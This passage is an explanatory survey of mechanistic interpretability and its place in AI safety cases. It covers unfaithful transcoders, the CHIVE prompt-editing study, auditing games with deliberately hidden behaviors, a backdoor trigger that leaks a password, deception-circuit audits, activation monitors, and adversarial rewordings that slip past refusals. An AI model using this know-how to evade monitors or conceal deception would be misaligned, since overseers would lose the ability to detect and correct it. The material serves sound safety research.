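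Unusual prompts are also hard to explain. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. In the graph, almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, a part of the computation that the transcoder had failed to capture. The researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal, though this is the kind of prompt a safety researcher would most want explained.

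A transcoder can also be accurate and still work differently from the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a preliminary note, shows this with a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate the network on data that repeated one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), many times. The transcoder learned a special feature for that input, but the network has no such feature.

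Suppose the feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result to the first three outputs. On the repeated input it gives 3 − 2 = 1, the correct value for each. If we change the first number to 0.9, the network outputs 0.9, 1, 1, but the feature on its own gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, as if the second and third outputs depended on the first number. A researcher who checked only the repeated input would see a perfect match and draw the wrong graph. Olah largely removed the special feature by also training the transcoder to match how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs, though this has been shown only in the toy example.

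*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes another way to produce the right output through a different computation from the model's. In a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew, the transcoder replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps. The training penalty that keeps most features inactive can encourage this. In preliminary evidence from real language models, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes led to sharply different accounts of the same behavior.

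A simplified account can match a model's behavior better on new data while becoming less faithful as an explanation. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that, on an adversarial set of texts, a transcoder for GPT-2 small changed the model's prediction loss by 0.047. Fine-tuning the transcoder reduced the change to 0.011 but also lowered one measure of its faithfulness from 0.735 to 0.579.

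*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a practical way to check whether a replacement is faithful to the original model. Researchers can compare performance when they replace one layer at a time, replace all layers while giving each the original model's activations, and replace all layers while letting errors carry forward. A perfectly faithful replacement would do about equally well in each case. Barez and colleagues still list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems. Researchers can't attribute a finding from the replacement to the original model until they have tested it there.

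### Testing explanations by editing the prompt

Editing inputs is the most direct way to separate rival causes, but researchers have usually written the edited inputs by hand, for one behavior at a time. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates the process with a system called CHIVE, then uses the results to test interpretability tools.

CHIVE samples 30 responses from a model on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. An AI investigator reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes a fixed yes-or-no question to detect the behavior, proposes possible causes, and runs around 10 to 15 experiments. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, samples 30 new responses, and has another model count how often the behavior occurs. An AI judge then checks whether the experiments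 support the explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, max, then adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma put the range at 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30.

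| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

These results support the explanation that the names mislead Gemma and count against the surrounding code as the cause. They don't show how the names have this effect inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behavior that such experiments can test, so here it means a predictive claim, not an account of a circuit.

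The researchers turned the experiments into a prediction test. Each item consists of a behavior, an edit, and the claim that the edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded everything in between. Renaming the parameters a and b therefore gives a true claim, and adding the comment gives a false one. Asking Gemma to look for bugs changed the rate by 44 points, so that edit would be excluded. Excluding the middle range makes the labels more reliable but removes the harder cases.

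An AI predictor then estimated how likely each claim was to be true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the conversation and the claim. In the others, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations:

- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Natural-language autoencoders describe an activation in ordinary prose.
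- Sparse autoencoders break an activation into features, each with a short label.

None of the tools improved the predictions. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, with each of three models as the predictor. The score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
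|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers varied the number of tool calls. They had filtered the claims, keeping those with a concrete cause, a reproducible effect and an edit that changed only one thing. These filters could have favored the baseline by removing puzzling cases, so the researchers repeated the test without the filters. On all 4,433 claims about Gemma, the tools still gave no improvement, and scores were a few points lower overall. The unfiltered set still leaves out edits with middling effects.

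The tools changed the predictor's predictions but did not reliably improve them. In one case, Gemma had to look up information about a streaming channel that the user hadn't named. Gemma filled in "xqc", copying it from a default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. Because xQc is a famous streamer, the natural-language autoencoder described famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that the default setting didn't matter. The descriptions generally mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but an AI judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

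The study excluded activation patching, steering and other interventions, because changing the model's activations can come close to running the experiment that the predictor has to forecast. It also didn't test circuits or tools that read the model's weights, though the researchers suggest that such access may be necessary to connect a cause with its effect. The result is evidence against relying on the three tools that were tested to choose between explanations, but it provides little evidence about whether a well-tested circuit account would help. We also don't know the highest achievable score, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

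A predictor can evidently do well without an account of the mechanism, although Sharkey and colleagues call it difficult, and arguably impossible, to predict a model's behavior accurately in new situations without understanding its internals. Predictors given only the conversation scored above 0.8, though each new prompt was a small edit of one they had seen. Training on examples also helps. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on CHIVE's results to predict how edits would affect its own behavior, and it did almost as well as Opus 4.8. A different model trained on the same examples did just as well as Qwen, so there was no sign that Qwen's predictions relied on special information about its own workings.

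### Why auditing games gave better results

Karvonen and colleagues chose their three tools because the same kinds of tool had done well in auditing games. In these games, researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden behavior and an auditor tries to discover it. The researchers judge a tool by how much it improves the auditor's success.

Fine-tuning a model for one narrow purpose may make the behavior unusually easy to find. In one game, a model has a secret word it must not reveal. An auditor can look for concepts that are active inside the model but absent from the conversation, and the secret word is likely to be among them. This strategy doesn't work for the randomNum error because its cause, the names max and min, appears in the prompt, along with dozens of other things that could have caused it.

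The tasks also differ. The auditor in a game starts with almost no idea what to look for, so even an unreliable hint is valuable. In the CHIVE test, the predictor already has a proposed cause and must judge whether it is correct. The researchers argue that proposing causes is often the easier part. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly, and asked two older language models to guess the cause from only a description of the behavior. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

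Results also vary within auditing games. *AuditBench* (2026) compares tools on models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. Tools with access to a model's internals helped on some of the models but did worse than the best tools that only prompt the model, and their success depended on how the researchers had trained in the hidden behavior. Success in a game is good evidence that a tool can detect behavior implanted in that way, but a problem that arose in ordinary training may not leave similar traces.

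### Benchmarks with known mechanisms

Researchers can check an account's predictions about a real language model, but they can't compare the account with the model's actual mechanism, which is unknown. Some benchmarks allow this comparison by using models whose mechanism is known. InterpBench, from 2024, consists of small transformers trained to carry out specified algorithms, including a simplified version of indirect object identification. During training, its developers used interchange interventions to make chosen components carry out the algorithm's steps, and penalized any effect of the other components on the output. They therefore know which components a correct circuit should contain.

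MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, followed in 2025. One part scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for locating a given variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. Most of its models are ordinary language models whose correct circuits nobody knows. MIB scores circuits in those models by faithfulness, so the scores have the general weaknesses of faithfulness measures. It also includes a model from InterpBench so that researchers can compare the connections a method finds with the known ones.

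When researchers already know a model's mechanism, they can measure errors that they couldn't measure otherwise. They can count how many real parts a method misses and how many irrelevant ones it adds. They can also write deliberately wrong accounts and see how many pass a test such as causal scrubbing, which gives the test's false-positive rate. Olah's absolute-value network is a small example, since researchers could recognize the special feature as a mistake only because they knew how the network actually worked.

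Success on these models may not carry over to others, because developers built these models to have clear-cut circuits. Training an InterpBench model discourages anything outside the circuit from affecting the output, but GPT-2 small has backup heads, negative name movers and components that serve many tasks. A method could recover every InterpBench circuit and still miss a backup head, because the benchmark did not require finding one.

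Failure on a built model is easier to interpret. If a method can't find a mechanism that someone deliberately put in a small model that does little else, there is little reason to trust it on a large one. Developers could make success more informative by adding some of the complications of real models, such as a second route to the same answer, and keeping the built models hidden from the people who design the methods.

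## What a safety argument needs from a mechanistic account

Developers have to decide whether to train or release a model long before anyone has a complete account of how it works. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies justify such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI developers have begun to adopt the practice. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers of the most capable models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of industries such as aviation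 and nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases.

### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model will not help anyone build a biological weapon". The developer divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence, such as test results. Inferences connect the evidence to the smaller claims, and the smaller claims to the main one. A reviewer can accept all the evidence and still reject the case because one inference fails. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that the argument may not be purely deductive, so reviewers also have to judge how much confidence it deserves.

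*Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments a developer can use into four types, which become relevant in turn as AI grows more powerful. The last column of the table lists what a mechanistic account might add to each type.

| Argument | Claim | Possible role of a mechanistic account |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Checking that a dangerous ability is absent |
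| Control | The AI can't cause a catastrophe given the control measures around it | Supporting a monitor that reads the model's activations |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause great harm but behaves well | Explaining why it behaves well, and whether that reason will still apply elsewhere |
| Deference | Developers can rely on the judgment of a truthful AI | Checking whether the AI's statements match what it represents internally |

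An account can also be a check on other evidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests using mechanistic understanding to verify the results of imperfect methods such as unlearning, which is meant to remove a dangerous ability from a trained model.

### From 92% agreement to a safety claim

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's residual stream that seems to signal danger. According to their account, the model refuses a request when this signal is strong and answers when it is weak. They collect 1,000 requests, set aside 200 as ambiguous, and correctly predict the model's response to 736 of the other 800. They report that the mechanism predicts refusals in 92% of clear cases. The developer then concludes in its safety case that the model will refuse dangerous requests.

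This inference fails even if the account is correct, because agreement measures how well the account predicts the model, not how often the model refuses. The 800 clear requests might divide as follows.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong signal | 430 | 24 |
| Weak signal | 40 | 306 |

The account correctly predicts the model's behavior on 430 + 306 = 736 requests. But suppose 50 of the 306 are dangerous. The model then gave dangerous help 50 times, and all 50 count as correct predictions. An account that perfectly predicted an unsafe model would score 100%.

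The developer therefore needs the refusal rate on dangerous requests, which anyone can measure without looking inside the model. The mechanistic account could add a reason to expect that rate to hold on requests nobody has tried. To use the account this way, the developer needs five more premises.

| Premise | What the developer has to show | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The account also holds for the requests set aside | The signal is unreliable when a request has both harmless and harmful uses |
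| Completeness | Nothing outside the account can override the signal | Another mechanism makes the model answer if the request is part of a long coding task |
| Stability on new inputs | The same signal controls refusals on untested kinds of request | The signal is weak in less common languages |
| Stability after further training | Later training leaves the mechanism in place | Training for helpfulness teaches the model to ignore the signal |
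| Behavior under adversarial prompts | People who try to defeat the mechanism can't | A user finds wording that makes the request clear without triggering the signal |

The developer can test stability on new inputs before release, but the inputs will keep changing afterwards. Barez and colleagues warn that interpretability tools can fail silently. For example, developers can reduce toxic output by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to a model's activations. Steering may stop working on new slang or in another language without triggering an error. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers keep measuring how well such tools work on live data and test them with inputs designed to make them fail.

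Further training is a particular problem for the kind of safety case OpenAI proposes, which a developer writes before continuing to train. Researchers can study only the current version of the model, which the training is meant to change. They would have to repeat the important tests on later versions and check for new mechanisms.

Adversarial prompts make averages much less informative. Suppose the model gives dangerous help on only one in 1,000 rewordings of a request. A user who tries 1,000 independent rewordings has about a 63% chance of succeeding. A skilled attacker would do better, and a published account could help them by describing the signal to avoid. Barez and colleagues suggest testing a system against attackers who know all about its safeguards.

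Doubts about the premises also add up. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five, the probability that all of them hold could be as low as 75%. It would be about 77% if the premises were independent, and 95% only if they always failed together.

### Why the ambiguous cases matter most

Coverage is hard to do without, even though it concerns only a fifth of the requests, because the usual reasons for setting requests aside are also reasons to expect trouble. Human labelers tend to disagree about requests that have both harmless and harmful uses, such as a question about which household chemicals produce toxic gas. When the model's decision is close, influences from outside the account can easily change it. Attackers also have an incentive to make dangerous requests look innocent, which moves those requests into the ambiguous group.

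Suppose a better-behaved model gives dangerous help on 2 of the 800 clear requests and 20 of the 200 ambiguous ones. Excluding the ambiguous requests, as the researchers did, would leave out 20 of the 22 dangerous answers, or 91%. The overall rate of dangerous answers is 2.2%, but it would be 5.1% for an attacker who made half of their requests ambiguous.

Real ambiguous requests could also be less dangerous than clear ones, if people disagree about them because the possible harm is slight. The developer can find out by scoring the model's response and the severity of the possible harm for a random sample of the excluded requests.

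Developers can also build the exclusion into the product. If the system sends every ambiguous request to a human reviewer, the safety case no longer depends on predicting how the model would have answered. This works only if the system can detect these requests before it responds, so the exclusion can't be defined as the cases where the account fails.

### Matching the claim to the use

Many uses of an account don't need all five premises. The table lists them roughly from the least demanding to the most.

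| Use | What the account has to get right | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | Very little, if someone tests each suggestion | Run an experiment on the suggested cause |
| Choosing tests | Where failures are more likely | See whether these tests find more failures than ordinary ones |
| Supporting a monitor | The predictive claim, on the inputs the monitor will see | Count missed cases and false alarms on new and adversarial inputs |
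| Diagnosing a known failure | The localization claim, and often the algorithmic claim, for the inputs that fail | See whether a repair based on the diagnosis works |
| Arguing that a dangerous mechanism is absent | The completeness claim, for every input the safety case covers | No direct check exists |

Researchers who pursue a wrong hypothesis lose some time, so tools can be worth using to suggest hypotheses even if, like those Karvonen and colleagues tested, they don't help anyone judge whether a proposed cause is right. An account used to choose tests can do more harm if a developer drops other tests because the account implies they are unnecessary.

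A monitor can work without a correct claim about the model's algorithm, because it only needs a signal that correlates with the dangerous behavior. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical monitor that tracks a model's features as the model writes. If features for explosives begin to activate features for a particular chemical and influence the next word, the system pauses and calls for human review. They also cite evidence that a model's activations can reveal deceptive behavior that ordinary testing misses.

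A monitor's usefulness depends heavily on its false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 92% of those but also flags 1% of harmless requests. Among a million requests, it catches 92 of the 100 dangerous ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, so reviewers have to read more than 100 harmless requests for each dangerous one they find. This ratio can't be calculated from the agreement figure alone.

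Diagnosis is easier to check because the failure is already known. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a hidden fault in a web service makes a model reveal an administrator's password when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Researchers add noise to the prompt so that the model no longer gives the password, then restore the normal activation of one MLP at a time to see which one most strongly brings the password back. They edit that MLP's weights so that the model stops instead of answering, and run the original prompt again. If the password no longer appears, the repair worked for that prompt. They still need to test the model on other tasks, since early editing methods often damaged general abilities. They also can't conclude that there is no second trigger, which would be a claim of absence.

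### Why absence is hardest to show

Researchers can show that a mechanism exists by finding it once, but they have to rule it out everywhere to show that it doesn't. Barez and colleagues imagine an audit that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, though one could still be in the other 70%.

We can estimate how much such an audit should reassure us. Suppose we thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance that the model had a deception circuit. If the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, and the auditors would certainly recognize it in the part they examined, the probability after the audit is

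(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7.2%

Examining 99% of the model would lower the probability to about 0.1%. Both figures are optimistic. Barez and colleagues only assume for the sake of the example that someone can measure how much of the model has been examined. Researchers also tend to start with the parts that are easiest to interpret, where a deception circuit may be less likely to be. If a deception circuit had only a 10% chance of being in the examined part, the audit would lower the probability from 10% to 9.1%.

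Examining only the features that seem relevant to a behavior can miss some of its causes. In one example, a safety team examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behavior, finds that none of them causes deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But features with innocent labels can also contribute to deception. Searching a replacement model can miss causes too, because the original model may compute the same output through a mechanism that the replacement lacks.

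Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much they examined and with which tools. For example, researchers could report that they found no deception circuit among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, which estimate how much each one contributes, rather than reporting that none exists. This wording is accurate, but a developer can't use it in a safety argument to establish that the model has no deception circuit.

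If a developer says that unlearning has removed a dangerous ability, researchers can refute the claim by finding the mechanism intact, but failing to find it doesn't confirm removal. A control argument may avoid the need to confirm removal, since the developer only has to show that the safeguards would contain the ability if it were present.

### How much to rely on internal evidence

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability can ever support a claim that a model lacks some property, and about how to measure progress. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the skeptical case to Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. The skeptics wanted researchers to test interpretability against other methods on a practical task. They accepted that research without such a test could be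 worthwhile if there was a clear argument that it would eventually be useful.

One reason for preferring practical tasks was that percentages of performance explained can be misleading. Measured against a badly damaged model, GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's performance, because so much of predicting text is basic grammar and common words. By the skeptics' rough estimate, an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would do no better than its weaker predecessor, GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovered 90% might therefore cover only what weaker and less dangerous models can also do. The skeptics suggested that large models would need explanations that recover about 99%.

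Nanda found this argument compelling but disputed the threshold. The important difference between two models may be a few cases that only the stronger one gets right, and explaining those cases would then matter more than raising the overall percentage. Explaining the gist of a mechanism can also be useful. But Nanda, too, was pessimistic about listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one, which might require something like 99.9%.

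A practical task is a good test of a method for that task, but success at steering doesn't validate the explanation behind the method. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that a steering method needs further justification even if it works, because someone still has to define "works" and a benchmark may leave out cases that matter after deployment.

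In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argued that neither interpretability nor behavioral testing was likely to detect deception with high reliability, and recommended using interpretability as one of several layers of defense. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a more ambitious goal the same year in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI, and wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He argued that it would be unacceptable for people not to understand how such powerful and economically important systems work.

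By November 2026, Barez and colleagues were closer to Nanda's position. They think waiting for complete understanding may be impractical and would delay useful applications. Partial understanding with strong behavioral safeguards may be enough for ordinary AI services, they think, though they make an exception for high-stakes uses. But they expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term because it can find failures that behavioral tests miss.

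Anthropic has also committed to combining behavioral evidence with its interpretability research in alignment assessments of its Claude models, which it will include in system cards (the reports that accompany new models) or risk reports. It will check its methods on models it has deliberately misaligned. These exercises can show how often the methods find a known problem, but they have the same limits as auditing games.

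The value of another layer of safety checks depends on whether it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose behavioral tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 20%. If their failures are unrelated, only 2% of dangerous models pass both. If every dangerous model that passes the behavioral tests also passes the internal check, 10% still pass both, and the internal check adds nothing. Developers should measure how many problems an internal check finds in models that have already passed the behavioral tests. An internal check could be valuable by this measure even if it is far from the 99% that the skeptics wanted, but that wouldn't justify relying on it alone.

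### Auditing an account

In 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed that interpretability researchers develop shared guidelines for auditing one another's studies, which would help reviewers decide whether the evidence for an account is good enough to use. The audits would take place on a public platform that also collects replications, criticisms and negative results. Lan and colleagues call for minimal guidelines that researchers keep revising, and say that nobody should rely on an audit system until people have tested it in practice.

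They offer a ten-step audit for activation patching as an example. Auditors first define the behavior and hypothesis, collect the code and data, and check the prompts and replacement activations. They then check that the measure and the patched components fit the claim, and record how the model performs before patching. Finally, they reproduce some of the results, vary the main choices, and look for other explanations, including redundant components.

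They illustrate the audit with a hypothetical model that reads descriptions of patients' symptoms and flags possible heart attacks as urgent. A patching study has identified components that seem to make this decision. Its data and code pass every check, and the auditors reproduce its results. But the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditors compare "urgent" with "not urgent", they find that several of the components have little effect or the opposite effect.

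Suppose "urgent" and "not urgent" each have a probability of 20%, and unrelated words share the remaining 60%. If a patch raises both answers to 30%, the probability of "urgent" rises by half, but the model's preference between the two answers doesn't change. The auditors therefore won't accept the study as a basis for clinical decisions until someone repeats it with a better measure.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a narrower standard. For each result that seems to support a claim, researchers have to specify a control that could show the claim to be unsupported. The control should resemble the real intervention as closely as possible but carry no information about the variable in question. The evidence for the claim is only the difference between the two effects:

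specificity = Δ(real intervention) − Δ(control)

Eftekharizadeh tested this on multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, the cue made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common. When the models then explained their answers, they rarely mentioned the cue. Eftekharizadeh investigated whether the computation behind the explanation used the cue anyway.

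In the strongest case, researchers could read the cue very accurately from a direction in one model's activations, and changing the activations along that direction had a larger effect than changing them along a comparable random direction. Many studies would stop at that comparison, but Eftekharizadeh also used the same procedure to fit a direction after scrambling the cue labels on the prompts. The direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on the identity of the cue. In a fourth model, one result passed its control, but the pass is hard to interpret because the real and control interventions changed the activations by different amounts.

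The same control would be useful for the refusal signal. If strengthening the signal raises the refusal rate by 40 points, but strengthening a direction fitted to scrambled labels raises it by 28, then only the 12-point difference is evidence that the signal's information about danger matters.

Eftekharizadeh stresses that a failed control shows only that researchers haven't established the claim. The model may still use the variable in a way the test didn't cover. For the same reason, a safety case shouldn't treat a failure to establish that a model uses dangerous information as evidence that it doesn't.

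The two standards would catch different problems with the refusal claim.

| Problem | The audit | The scrambled control |
|---|---|---|
| The measure makes a weak effect look strong | Catches it | May miss it |
| Other changes of a similar size alter refusals too | Catches it if the auditors run a suitable control | Catches it |
| The researchers dropped the ambiguous requests | Catches it if the auditors check how the researchers chose the prompts | Misses it |
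| A mechanism outside the account overrides the signal | May catch it | Misses it |
| The model answers some dangerous requests, as the account predicts | Misses it | Misses it |

Mahale's test of whether a statement is consistent enough to file would add a check on how much the conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. It would miss the last problem too, because all three standards are for evaluating the account and not the model's safety.

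A developer can address that problem by applying Eftekharizadeh's idea to the safety claim itself and stating in advance which results would disprove it. Any dangerous answer would disprove the claim that the model will refuse dangerous requests, and the strength of the signal would show whether it failed to detect the danger or detected it without causing a refusal. If the developer claims instead that the model refuses at least 99.9% of dangerous requests, the safety case should state which requests the figure covers and how many failures in how many independent tests would lead the developer to withdraw the claim.
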